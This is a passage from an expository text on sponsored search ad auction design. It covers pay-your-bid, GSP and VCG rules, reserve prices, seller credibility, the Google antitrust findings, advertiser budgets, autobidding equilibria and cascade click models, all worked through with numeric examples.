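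The truthful auction would also earn 10 cents in this example, but neither it nor GSP has a reserve price here. A search engine that knew every click was worth $1 could set a reserve of $1 and collect the full 90 cents under any of the rules. The model therefore shows that pay-your-bid can earn more than GSP when there is no reserve, but not that it earns more than a truthful auction with a well-chosen reserve.

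The advantage also depends on how much quality varies. As the variation shrinks, a stable equilibrium exists for fewer slot weights, and none exists when quality is fixed. With less variation, or with different values per click, either rule can raise more revenue. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz suggest that pay-your-bid suits ads on other websites, where the search engine has to guess the user's interests, and GSP suits search pages, where the query reveals them. Google's choices fit this pattern. It moved AdSense, its system for other websites, to a first-price auction and kept the second-price format for search.

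### Revenue without a known distribution

Myerson's auction requires knowing the distribution of values, and estimating it from bids can undo the auction's truthfulness. If today's bids set tomorrow's reserve, an advertiser has a reason to bid low today, even when each day's auction is truthful on its own. A search engine can avoid this by basing each advertiser's reserve only on the other advertisers' bids. Yahoo wanted one reserve per keyword, adjusted only for ad quality, and treated the incentive to bid low as small enough to ignore.

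A search engine can set a good price with very little information about advertisers' values. Suppose it offers a single advertiser a price equal to one other value drawn at random from the same distribution. If values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $10, this earns $1.67 per click on average, two thirds of the $2.50 that the best price earns. Hartline and Yan cite a result by Dhangwatnotai and colleagues that, in settings like this, an auction built on a single sample earns at least half of the maximum for any regular distribution. The method can fail badly for irregular distributions like the one in the "jaguar" example.

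Hartline and Yan drop the distribution and look for an auction that does reasonably well for any set of values. Since no single auction is best for every set, they need a benchmark, and they use the most a seller could earn from envy-free prices if it knew the values. Prices are envy-free if no advertiser would rather have another's clicks at the price the other pays.

In the running example, the most profitable envy-free outcome shows only advertiser 1 and charges it $10 a click, for $2,000 an hour. This revenue is not a feasible target for any truthful auction, because advertiser 1's price can depend only on its rivals' bids, which don't indicate whether it values a click at $10 or $100. Hartline and Yan therefore lower the highest value to match the second highest before computing their benchmark. With values of $4, $4 and $2, the best envy-free outcome sells both slots at $4 a click,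 so the benchmark is $1,200 an hour.

They prove that some truthful slot auction always earns at least 1/6.5 of this benchmark. For the running example, the guarantee is only $185, far less than the $800 that VCG earns without a reserve. The guarantee is more useful when VCG earns little. Suppose two slots get 200 and 199 clicks an hour, two advertisers value a click at $10, and a third values it at nothing. VCG charges each advertiser only for the harm it causes the others, so it earns $10 an hour. The benchmark is $3,990, so the auction with the guarantee earns at least $613.

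The benchmark is also at least as high as the revenue of the best truthful auction for any distribution, apart from the adjustment to the top value. An auction whose revenue is close to the benchmark for every set of values is therefore reasonably close to Myerson's optimum for every distribution.

#### Turning slots into identical items

Hartline and Yan reach this result by splitting a slot auction into simpler auctions. The running example is equivalent to one auction in which a single advertiser wins 100 clicks and another in which two advertisers win 100 clicks each. Under truthful prices, the first earns $4 × 100 = $400 and the second earns $2 × 100 = $200 from each of its two winners, for a total of $800, as before.

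Any truthful auction for identical items can replace the auctions in this split. The search engine calculates how many clicks each advertiser should expect, then randomizes the order of the ads so that each advertiser gets that number on average. The revenue guarantee is the same as for identical items.

One such auction uses random sampling. The search engine flips a coin to put each advertiser in either a sample or a market. It calculates virtual values from the sample's bids and uses them to sell clicks to the market. Bidding truthfully is optimal because an advertiser in the market can't affect the virtual values, and one in the sample can't win anything. Revenue depends on the coin flips. If only advertiser 2 is in the sample, the market faces a reserve of $4, and advertiser 1 pays $800 an hour for the first slot. If only advertiser 1 is in the sample, the reserve is $10 and nothing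 sells.

The proven guarantee for this version is only a fiftieth of the benchmark. When a page has few bidders, shutting out half of them at random also loses a lot of welfare. A search engine with records of thousands of auctions would do better to use them to estimate the distribution.

### The seller's incentive to cheat

So far we have assumed that the search engine follows its own rules, but it learns from an honest bid exactly how much more it could charge. Under VCG, advertiser 1 bids $10 and pays $600 an hour. The search engine could pretend that advertiser 2 had bid $9.90 instead of $4, and charge advertiser 1 100 × $9.90 + 100 × $2 = $1,190. Advertiser 1 sees only its own bid, slot and price, so it can't tell. If it suspects this, it will bid less than its value, and the auction is no longer truthful in practice. The search engine could also inflate prices this way under GSP.

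Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the seller does best by following the rules, even when it could break them in ways no single bidder would detect. They study auctions of one item in which only the winner pays and which maximize revenue, with bidders whose values come independently from the same distribution. They find that no such auction can be sealed-bid, truthful and credible at once:

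| Auction | Sealed bids | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with a reserve | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price with a reserve | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending with a reserve | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the seller can't raise the price by inventing a rival. In an ascending auction, the seller could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but this risks losing the sale. Suppose values are between $0 and $10, the reserve is $5, and the last rival drops out at $6. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $6 to $10. If the seller keeps raising the price to $7, the bidder stays with probability 3/4, so the seller's expected revenue is $5.25 instead of a certain $6.

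Search engines sell ads in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to run an ascending auction with the advertisers themselves, so they must choose between a truthful auction and a credible one. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz count credibility as an advantage of pay-your-bid auctions.

A search engine can still cheat when advertisers pay their own bids. If it ranks by bid times quality, it could understate an ad's quality so that the advertiser has to bid more to keep its slot. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that if only the seller knows its cost for the item, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can be. The best reserve depends on that cost, so bidders who don't know it can't tell whether the seller is using the right reserve. A search engine has such a cost if irrelevant ads annoy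 users and only the search engine can measure how much. Announcing reserves publicly would help.

#### What the court found about Google

The antitrust case *United States v. Google* is rare evidence of how a search engine uses its freedom to change an auction. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had monopoly power over text ads on search pages. The Justice Department's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the central finding from his opinion, that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

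Google raised its ad prices through small auction changes that it rarely announced. The only apparent limits on those prices, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in AdExchanger, were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity". Google's advertising revenue rose from almost $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, although much of that growth came from an increase in searches.

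The court's quoted findings concern changes to the rules, not invented bids or charges above what the rules allowed, so they differ from the cheating in Akbarpour and Li's model. But the effect on an advertiser is similar, because its price goes up and it can't tell whether a rival or the search engine is responsible. A truthful payment rule wouldn't have prevented this, because Google could have raised its reserves or changed its ranking weights under VCG too. Honest bidding would still have been optimal in each auction, at the higher prices.

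Competition limits such increases better than the payment rule does. Myerson's reserve assumes that an excluded advertiser cannot advertise elsewhere, which is more accurate for a search engine without strong rivals. Microsoft's Bing earned less than $12 billion from advertising in 2022. The court also found that Google had given advertisers less information in their reports about the searches that triggered their ads, and had stopped letting them opt out of having their keywords matched to related searches.

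## Advertisers whose preferences need more than one number

The staircase prices make honest bidding optimal for an advertiser that wants the largest possible profit and values every click equally. Many advertisers have other preferences. A brand may want to appear near the top of the page or not at all. A small shop may have $500 to spend, whatever a click is worth to it. A marketing department may buy as many clicks as it can at an acceptable price, without working out the profit on each. One value per click doesn't fully describe any of these preferences, and these advertisers may gain by lying in an auction that is truthful for profit maximizers.

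### Advertisers that want only the top slots

If a click is worth different amounts in different slots, as some of the evidence suggests, an advertiser could report a value for each slot, and VCG would still be truthful. Aggarwal, Feldman and Muthukrishnan (2006), in *Bidding to the Top*, propose something closer to what search engines already ran. Each advertiser submits one bid per click and names the lowest slot it will accept. The search engine fills the slots from the top. For each slot it holds a second-price auction among the remaining advertisers that accept it, and the winner then leaves the auction. In this example the minimum price is 5 cents:

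| Advertiser | Bid | Lowest slot it accepts | Slot it gets | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | Fifth | First | $4 |
| B | $4 | Fifth | Second | $3 |
| C | $3 | Second | None | None |
| D | $2 | Fifth | Third | $0.05 |

C doesn't win a slot, but it sets B's price because it was competing for the second one. If the search engine took C off the list before setting prices, B would pay only $2, although C would have beaten a bid of $2.50. But if the search engine set prices from the full list of bids, an advertiser could refuse every slot below the second, bid too little to win either of the top two, and raise the price of an ad further down at no risk to itself.

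When no advertiser refuses a slot, this auction is GSP, so it isn't truthful. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, like GSP, it has an envy-free equilibrium with the same slots and payments as VCG, and that no other envy-free equilibrium gives any advertiser a higher profit.

The bids in that equilibrium can be far from honest. Suppose two slots get 101 and 100 clicks. A click is worth $2 to A, which accepts either slot, and $1 to B, which accepts only the first. The best arrangement puts B on top and creates $301 of value. Honest bids put A on top, leave the second slot empty and create $202. To reach the equilibrium that matches VCG, A has to work out that it should bid about 2 cents, a hundredth of its value. A then gets the second slot for free, and B pays $2 in total for the first.

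Even this equilibrium can disappear if advertisers may also refuse high slots. Suppose three slots get 100, 99 and 98 clicks. A values a click at $3 and accepts only the first slot, B values it at $2 and accepts only the second and third, and C values it at $1 and accepts any. VCG ranks them A, B, C and charges them totals of $2, $1 and nothing. C is the only rival for each of the top two slots, so its bid sets the price per click for both. For A to pay $2, C would have to bid 2 cents, and B would then pay $1.98 instead of $1.

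### A value and a maximum price for every slot

*General Auction Mechanism for Search Advertising* (Aggarwal, Muthukrishnan and colleagues, 2008) lets each advertiser report two numbers for each slot, what the slot is worth to it and the most it can pay. The second can be lower than the first, just as a house may be worth more to a buyer than the bank will lend. The search engine can also set a minimum price for each advertiser in each slot.

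The mechanism finds a stable matching, an assignment of slots and prices that no advertiser wants to leave. An advertiser would want to leave if it could make more profit in another slot without paying more than its maximum there. The price it would pay is the slot's current price or its own minimum price for that slot, whichever is higher. Apart from ties, one stable matching is at least as good for every advertiser as any other, and the mechanism chooses that one. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that reporting all the numbers honestly is then a dominant strategy. Even a group of advertisers can't benefit by lying together, provided they don't pay one another.

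The result is VCG if every maximum equals the advertiser's value, and GSP if every advertiser wants the highest slot it can get below a single maximum price per click. Both kinds of advertiser can take part in the same auction, since their reports show which kind they are. But bids are more complicated, with 16 numbers for a page of eight slots.

### Budgets

A spending limit is enough to make VCG untruthful. In the running example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to advertisers 1, 2 and 3. Suppose advertiser 1 can't spend more than $500 an hour. If it bids its true value of $10, it wins the first slot but owes $600 an hour, which it can't pay. It does better by bidding $3, which wins it the second slot for $200 an hour and leaves a profit of $800. Capping each advertiser's payment at its stated budget wouldn't restore truthfulness, because advertisers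 would then understate their budgets.

The stable-matching mechanism can handle this limit because the limit applies to a single auction. Advertiser 1 reports $500 as its maximum for either slot. It gets the second slot for $200, and advertiser 2 gets the first for $500, since at any lower price advertiser 1 would want the first slot and could afford it. Advertiser 1 can't gain by overstating its limit, because the first slot would then cost it $600, which is more than it can pay. Welfare falls from $2,400 to $1,800 an hour.

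#### Why private budgets are harder

Advertisers' budgets usually cover a day or a whole campaign, so one budget can pay for clicks from many searches. With such budgets, no truthful auction can always maximize welfare. Researchers instead aim for a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that no further trade among the bidders and the seller would benefit everyone involved.

A clinching auction achieves this if budgets are public. The price rises, and whenever a bidder's rivals can no longer afford everything that is left, the bidder buys the part they can't afford at the current price. Suppose a search engine is selling two blocks of 100 clicks. Advertisers X and Y both value each click at $10, and X has a budget of $600 and Y has $500.

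- Just above $250 a block, Y can afford only one block, so X buys the other for $250.
- X has $350 left and drops out when the price passes that amount, so Y buys the last block for $350.

If Y claims to have $700, X is the first to be unable to afford both blocks. Y then buys one for $300, and X pays $400 for the other. Y saves $50 by lying and never comes near its real limit.

*Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) reports that Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved this auction is the only truthful one with a Pareto-optimal result when budgets are public. It isn't truthful when budgets are private, so no deterministic auction is both truthful and Pareto-optimal in that case.

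Random payments can solve this problem. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* shows that when the good is infinitely divisible, a bidder can't gain by understating its budget. To deter overstatement, the seller can randomly charge a bidder either its whole reported budget or nothing, with probabilities that keep its average payment unchanged. A bidder that overstated its budget might then owe more than it has. This auction is truthful in expectation, but an advertiser might not accept a random bill.

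Budgets are harder to handle when slots have different weights. Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger (2012), in *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits*, show that even with one value per bidder and public budgets, no deterministic mechanism for indivisible items is truthful and Pareto-optimal without making some bidders worse off for taking part. A randomized mechanism can meet all three conditions, even with private budgets, but not if bidders can value each item separately. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) finds a similar impossibility for known budgets when each additional item is worth less to a bidder than the last.

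Another approach is to accept less than the best outcome and measure the loss in liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) gives truthful auctions for identical items that achieve at least half of the best liquid welfare when budgets are public. With private budgets and submodular values, the paper's guarantee weakens as the number of bidders grows.

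### Advertisers that want clicks instead of profit

Budgets are easier to handle if advertisers have a simpler goal than maximizing profit. Feldman, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2008), in *A Truthful Mechanism for Offline Ad Slot Scheduling*, assume that an advertiser wants as many clicks as possible, subject to a daily budget and a maximum price per click. They chose this goal partly because Borgs and colleagues had shown that, under reasonable conditions, no truthful auction for profit-maximizing bidders with budgets sells everything.

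With one slot, their mechanism lowers a single price until the advertisers willing to pay it have enough money to buy all the clicks. Suppose the slot gets 300 clicks a day. A will pay up to $2 a click and has $100, B will pay up to $1 and has $50, and C will pay up to 25 cents and has $80. The price stops at 50 cents, where A and B can buy all 300 clicks with their $150. A gets 200 clicks and B gets 100. If B bid 40 cents, the price would fall to 40 cents, A's money would buy 250 clicks, and only 50 would be left for B. B would pay less per click but get half as many, which is worse for an advertiser that wants as many clicks as possible.

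With several slots, the search engine must also ensure that no ad appears twice on a page. To do this, the mechanism lowers the price until it can fill a block of slots exactly, then repeats the process for the remaining slots. It remains truthful, but it assumes that the search engine knows the day's clicks in advance and that they all come from one kind of search.

#### Why GSP is truthful for them

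Without budgets, the auction that search engines already used is truthful for such advertisers. Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017), in *GSP*, study value maximizers, which want the most clicks they can get at or below a maximum price per click and prefer a lower price only when the number of clicks is the same. Suppose advertiser 2 has a maximum of $4, and its rivals bid $5 and $2:

| Rule | Advertiser 2's bid | Clicks | Price per click | Profit if a click is worth $4 |
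|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | $4 | 100 | $2.00 | $200 |
| VCG | $6 | 200 | $3.50 | $100 |
| GSP | $4 | 100 | $2.00 | $200 |
| GSP | $6 | 200 | $5.00 | −$200 |

Under VCG, a profit maximizer should bid $4, but a value maximizer should bid $6, because the higher bid gets it twice as many clicks at a price it accepts. Under GSP, the first slot costs more than the value maximizer's maximum, so it should bid $4.

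The general argument is short. Under GSP, the price per click of each slot is the bid an advertiser has to beat to win it. A bid equal to its maximum therefore wins the highest slot it is willing to pay for. A higher bid could only win a slot that costs too much, and a lower bid could only lose clicks, since it wouldn't change the price of the same slot. (Exact ties need separate treatment.)

On the staircase graph, VCG charges advertiser 1 the area to the left of the steps, which is $600. GSP charges the price of the last step for every click, which is 200 × $4 = $800. Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* that GSP's way of pricing makes any monotone allocation rule truthful for value maximizers. This is a version of Myerson's result for value maximizers, with a different payment for the same allocation.

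#### Do real advertisers behave this way?

Wilkens and colleagues point out that advertisers usually judge a campaign by its return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. An advertiser that requires a return of 100 percent on a click worth $10 will pay at most $5 for it, and under GSP it can bid $5. Brand advertisers often have instructions to reach as many people as possible, and agencies that earn a commission on spending have little reason to save their clients' money.

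Taken literally, the model is implausible, since a value maximizer would rather pay $999 for something worth $1,000 than get something worth $999 for free. But an advertiser that cares about profit can behave the same way if it requires a minimum return. Suppose advertiser 1 insists on a 100 percent return, so it never pays more than $5 for a click worth $10. At $5 a click, the first slot earns it a profit of 200 × $5 = $1,000 an hour, as much as the second slot would if it were free. So it always wants the first slot at a price of $5 or less. An advertiser that requires a 100 percent return always prefers a higher slot it can get within its limit, as long as each slot gets at least twice as many clicks as the one below.

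Many pages don't meet that condition, but honest bidding may still be optimal against rivals' actual bids. Wilkens and colleagues checked over 100,000 auctions for ads in the stream of stories on Yahoo's home page. If every advertiser required a 100 percent return, then in 80 percent of the auctions no advertiser could gain by lying. If the required return was close to 200 percent, that share rose to nearly all.

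The data don't show what return advertisers required, and clicks may fall off down the page differently for ads in a stream of stories than for ads on a search page. Varian estimated that Google's advertisers got clicks worth 2 to 2.3 times their cost, which implies average returns of 100 to 130 percent, but an advertiser may earn a return without requiring it. Ads often changed position on Google and Yahoo in 2005, which also suggests that some advertisers were not simply bidding a fixed maximum.

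### When both kinds of advertiser compete

A search engine that accepts only one bid per advertiser can't use the same prices for advertisers who maximize profit and those who maximize value. *Sponsored Search Auction Design Beyond Single Utility Maximization* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combines the two goals by giving each advertiser an allowance. Advertisers don't mind spending money within the allowance, but they count anything beyond it as a cost. They never pay more than their clicks are worth. An advertiser with an allowance of zero maximizes profit, and one with an unlimited allowance maximizes value.

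If the search engine knows the allowances, their auction is truthful and comes as close to the best welfare as the designer likes. It rounds each bid down to a point on a fixed grid, ranks the rounded bids, and charges advertisers their own rounded bid until they have used up the allowance. After that, it charges staircase prices for additional clicks. Ignoring the rounding, advertiser 1 would pay the following for the first slot in the running example:

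| Allowance per hour | Payment |
|---|---|
| $0 | $600, as under VCG |
| $300 | $300 for the first 100 clicks + $400 for the next 100 = $700 |
| $2,000 or more | $2,000, its full bid |

Ties make the rounding necessary. Suppose two advertisers, each with a 50-cent allowance, bid $1 for a single slot, and the tie-breaking rule favors the first. If the second raises its bid slightly, it must win for welfare to be optimal. It must also pay more than $1, or it would exaggerate when its value was exactly $1. But it could then bid just below that price, still above $1, and win for less. So no deterministic truthful auction can always achieve the exact optimum. The grid keeps such small changes from mattering.

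The last row of the table shows a weakness of the model. With a bid just above $4, advertiser 1 would win the same 200 clicks for about $800. An advertiser that ignores the first $2,000 it spends gains nothing from the lower price, but a real one would surely prefer to save $1,200. Wilkens and colleagues' value maximizer also prefers the lower price, so this auction wouldn't be truthful for it.

If the allowances are private, an advertiser could gain by understating its own. For this case, Xu and colleagues use a randomized auction that ignores the reported allowances and guarantees only a constant fraction of the best possible welfare.

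### Software that bids for advertisers

Many advertisers now give a budget or a target to bidding software, usually the platform's own, which bids for them in every auction. The target normally applies to the average over a campaign, which undermines the argument that GSP is truthful for value maximizers. Suppose an advertiser wants as many clicks as possible at an average of $4 or less per click, and can get 100 clicks at $2 each in one auction and 100 at $6 each in another. A bid of $4 wins only the first auction, while a bid slightly above $6 wins both at an average of exactly $4.

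The standard model assumes that the software multiplies all of an advertiser's values by one number, its multiplier. For an advertiser with a budget, the multiplier is at most 1, and researchers call this pacing. For an advertiser with a return target, it is at least 1, up to some cap. In an autobidding equilibrium, every advertiser stays within its budget or meets its target, and any advertiser whose constraint is not binding has the highest multiplier allowed.

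#### How much welfare they lose

*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies shopping pages, where a seller can win several slots with different products. It proves that an equilibrium always exists under both GSP and VCG if each advertiser must keep its total payment at or below its total value. Equilibrium welfare is always at least half of the maximum, and no higher fraction can be guaranteed.

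An example with two separate keywords shows how nearly half of the welfare can be lost. Suppose "hiking boots" and "running shoes" each have one slot with 100 clicks. Advertiser 1 is the only bidder for "hiking boots", where a click is worth $10 to it, so it gets $1,000 of value for free. A click on "running shoes" is worth $10 to advertiser 2 and only 10 cents to advertiser 1. Advertiser 1's software, allowed to multiply its values by up to 200, bids $20 for "running shoes" and wins at $10 a click. Advertiser 1 has paid $1,000 for clicks worth $1,010, so it meets its target. To win the slot, advertiser 2 would have to pay $20 a click for clicks worth $10. Welfare is $1,010, compared with $2,000 if advertiser 2 had won "running shoes".

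The loss can't be much worse than this. Dütting and colleagues show that welfare plus revenue is always at least the best possible welfare. The targets keep revenue from exceeding welfare, so welfare is at least half of the best possible. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had found that GSP can lose almost all welfare when automated bidders can use a different multiplier in each auction.

Some equilibria have higher welfare than others, but finding a good one is hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that in second-price auctions, it is hard even to find an equilibrium with substantially more than half the welfare of the best one.

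#### How hard they are to compute

In a shopping auction, a seller's own products don't set each other's prices. Suppose a seller bids $10 and $8 for two products and wins both slots, while rivals bid $7 and $6. The seller pays $7 a click for each product. If the rival bidding $7 cuts its bid to $5, the seller pays $6 a click for each. One rival's multiplier can thus change many payments, even if that rival wins no slot.

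Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) prove in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* that this makes even very rough equilibria hard to find. Finding one is PPAD-hard even if the definition lets the software leave, say, 99 percent of a budget unspent without raising its bids. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The result holds for a single auction in which every product has a slot and all slots get the same number of clicks, so the difficulty comes entirely from GSP's prices. Liu (2026) proves a similar result in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* for budgets in separate second-price auctions, whether the software lowers its bids or skips some of the auctions.

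Exact equilibria are even harder to find, and some involve irrational numbers. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, prove that finding an exact equilibrium under GSP is FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) gives the same result for return targets in ordinary second-price auctions.

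*GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact equilibria can be found in polynomial time if the number of advertisers or slots is fixed. But even with three advertisers, the paper's bound on the running time grows with at least the 27th power of the number of products, so the bound is of no practical use. The hardness results above all concern the worst case, and typical markets may be easier. Still, they suggest that bidding software may never settle into the equilibria for which the welfare guarantees hold.

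#### Pacing when advertisers pay their own bids

Pay-your-bid auctions were unstable when advertisers bid for themselves, but they work much better with pacing software. In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) prove that pay-your-bid slot auctions with pacing have exactly one set of equilibrium multipliers. A platform can compute these multipliers with standard convex optimization, and the equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum possible liquid welfare.

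Suppose advertiser 1 in the running example has a budget of $500 an hour, and the others have no limit. The software cuts advertiser 1's bid from $10 to $4, tying it with advertiser 2. It then gives advertiser 1 the first slot a quarter of the time and the second slot otherwise. Advertiser 1 gets 125 clicks and spends exactly $500, and advertiser 2 gets 175 clicks for $700. Liquid welfare is $1,200 an hour. The maximum is $1,400, which is reached when advertiser 2 always has the first slot and advertisers 1 and 3 each have the second slot half the time.

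Advertiser 2 makes no profit, however, because it pays $4 for clicks worth $4. If it reported a value of $3 per click to the software, advertiser 1's bid would also fall to $3. Advertiser 1 would get about 167 clicks for its $500, and advertiser 2 would get about 133 clicks and make a profit of $133. The equilibrium is stable only because the software keeps using the reported values, and advertisers have good reason to report false ones.

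*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) reports earlier work showing that advertisers can gain by giving false instructions to bidding software in both first-price and second-price auctions. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) reports that there may be no equilibrium if advertisers choose their multipliers strategically.

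## Click rates that depend on the ad-slot pair or on the other ads

Sorting ads by score finds the best arrangement only if click rates are separable and an ad's clicks don't depend on the other ads on the page. The experiments that Goldman and Rao analyzed contradict the first condition, and the second is implausible because ads in one list compete for the same reader. Even if both conditions fail, each advertiser can still have a single private value per click. Click rates are public, so the advertiser's bid stays as simple as before and only the search engine's calculation gets harder.

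### A separate click rate for every ad and slot

The well-known brand's ad gets 110 clicks in the first slot and 100 in the second, and the unknown shop's ad gets 100 and 40. Suppose a click is worth $20 to the brand and $4 to the shop. The total value is 110 × $20 + 40 × $4 = $2,360 with the brand on top and 100 × $4 + 100 × $20 = $2,400 with the shop on top. The shop should go first, although the brand bids five times as much, because the brand would gain only 10 clicks by moving up and the shop would lose 60.

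VCG chooses this arrangement. The brand loses 10 clicks worth $20 each because of the shop, so the shop pays $200, or $2 a click. The brand pays nothing, because the shop gets its 100 clicks with or without the brand. If the brand bid more than $24, it would take the first slot and gain 10 clicks worth $200 in total, but it would pay $240 for the 60 clicks the shop would lose, so it does better to bid honestly.

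With more ads and slots, the search engine has to solve the same matching problem as when each bidder wants one item. Linear programming solves it quickly.

However complicated the click rates are, choosing the exact best arrangement never gives an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* gives the short proof. When the advertiser bids *y*, let *C* be its clicks in the chosen arrangement and *O* the value of everyone else's clicks. When it bids a higher amount *z*, call these *C*′ and *O*′. Each arrangement is the best one for its own bid:

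*yC* + *O* ≥ *yC*′ + *O*′

*zC*′ + *O*′ ≥ *zC* + *O*

Adding the inequalities leaves (*z* − *y*)(*C*′ − *C*) ≥ 0, so *C*′ is at least as large as *C*. The same argument works if the search engine chooses from any fixed set of arrangements, as long as it picks the best one, but not if it picks one that is only nearly the best.

### GSP when clicks aren't separable

When clicks are not separable, GSP has no single score for ranking ads. *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates* (Cavallo and Wilkens, 2014) extends GSP by selling the slots one at a time from the top. An advertiser's offer for a slot is its bid times the clicks its ad would get there. The highest offer wins, and the winner pays the second-highest offer and leaves the auction. If clicks are separable, this is ordinary GSP.

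With two slots, an efficient equilibrium always exists if ties go to the right advertiser, but the inefficient equilibria get worse. Suppose a click is worth $1 to both A and B:

| Advertiser | Clicks in slot 1 | Clicks in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 90 |

The best arrangement puts A first and yields welfare of $180. But if A bids nothing and B bids $1, B gets the first slot and A the second, both for free, and welfare is $110. Neither wants to change its bid, because A would have to beat B's offer of $100 to get first-slot clicks that are worth only $90 to A. GSP earns nothing here, while VCG would earn $10.

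If A got 99 clicks in the top slot and 1 in the second, and B got 100 and 99, the best arrangement would yield $198 and the bad equilibrium $101. Cavallo and Wilkens prove that the price of anarchy for two slots is 2 when nobody bids above its value, compared with 1.25 when clicks are separable.

GSP can also lose the equilibrium that matches VCG. Suppose a click is worth $1 to each of three advertisers:

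| Advertiser | Clicks in slot 1 | Clicks in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 10 |

The best arrangement puts A first and B second, and VCG charges them $60 and $20. Under GSP, C is B's only rival for the second slot, so B pays 10 times C's bid. B would pay $20 only if C bid $2, but C would then be offering $120 for the first slot, and A would pay at least that much. If nobody bids above its value, A pays at most $60 and B at most $10, so GSP earns at most $70 from the best arrangement, while VCG earns $80. GSP's locally envy-free equilibria earn at least as much as VCG when clicks are separable, but this example has no envy-free equilibrium.

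With three or more slots, GSP may have no equilibrium in fixed bids. With two, an equilibrium may depend on an exact tie. Suppose two ads each get 100 clicks in either slot, worth $1 per click, and a third gets 40 clicks in the first slot and 20 in the second, worth $2 per click. The first two ads win the slots, and the one in the first slot pays at least twice as much as the other for the same 100 clicks. It will stay there only if bidding less would lose it both slots. That happens only if the third ad exactly ties with the second-slot ad for the first slot, and the tie goes to the third ad.

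Cavallo and Wilkens give an example with three slots and four advertisers in which the advertiser that has to win a tie depends on everyone's values, so no tie-breaking rule fixed in advance gives an equilibrium for every set of values. The example uses ads that get exactly the same number of clicks in two slots, so it shows that GSP isn't guaranteed to have an equilibrium, not that it usually lacks one. They propose an auction in which advertisers bid separately for each slot and the search engine sells the slots in whatever order earns the most. This auction has an equilibrium with VCG's allocation and payments, but it requires more complicated bids than VCG, which gets the same result from one honest bid per advertiser.

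### Readers who stop at the first click

In the cascade model, an ad's clicks depend on the ads above it as well as on the ad and its slot. A reader starts at the top of the page, and at each ad either clicks and leaves or moves on to the next. Suppose three ads, from top to bottom, have click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, where an ad's click rate is the chance that a reader who reaches it clicks. The first ad gets clicks from 50 percent of readers. The other 50 percent reach the second ad, which gets clicks from 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of all readers. Only 30 percent reach the third, which gets clicks from 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of all readers despite having the highest click rate.

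#### How well the cascade fits

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine to compare four explanations of why higher results get more clicks. Simple models, in which attention fades down the page or some users click on the first result regardless, didn't fit well. The cascade model best explained clicks in the top few ranks. But these were ordinary search results, and people may read ads differently.

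Jeziorski and Segal (2015), in *What Makes Them Click*, studied ads directly, using records of individual users of Microsoft's search engine. They found that users click on ads out of order and that an ad's click rate depends on which ads it competes with. They estimated that ads would get 51 percent more clicks if they faced no competition. In an earlier version, *What Makes them Click* (2010), they simulated a search engine that matches ads to slots but ignores competition between them, and found losses of up to 16 percent of total welfare. Their model measures what users gain from the ads, so this figure doesn't apply directly to advertisers' value.

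Fershtman and Pavan (2026), in *Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search*, summarize findings that conflict with the cascade model. About half of the users didn't click on ads in the order displayed. Of those who clicked more than once, over half clicked on a higher ad after a lower one. An ad's click rate also depended on the ads below it, which have no effect in the cascade model.

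Fershtman and Pavan explain this with a model in which a shopper reads ads from the top but clicks on them in any order. After reading a promising first ad, she may read a second, click on it, and then return to the first. In their model the value of a click also depends on the slot, so one bid per click can't describe an advertiser's preferences exactly. Ads therefore do take clicks from the ads below them, as in the cascade model, but that model simplifies how this happens.

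#### The best order in a cascade

When readers leave after their first click, the best order for a given set of ads is by value per click, whatever their click rates. Suppose advertiser 1 values a click at $10 and has a click rate of 0.1, and advertiser 2 values a click at $4 and has a click rate of 0.5. Ranking by score puts advertiser 2 first, because 0.5 × $4 = $2 is more than 0.1 × $10 = $1. That order yields $2 + 0.5 × $1 = $2.50 per search, while the other yields $1 + 0.9 × $2 = $2.80.

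The order matters only when a reader would click on either ad, because the first ad then gets the click. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent, and the click is worth $6 more to advertiser 1, which accounts for the 30-cent difference. The same comparison applies to any two neighboring ads, so sorting by value is best.

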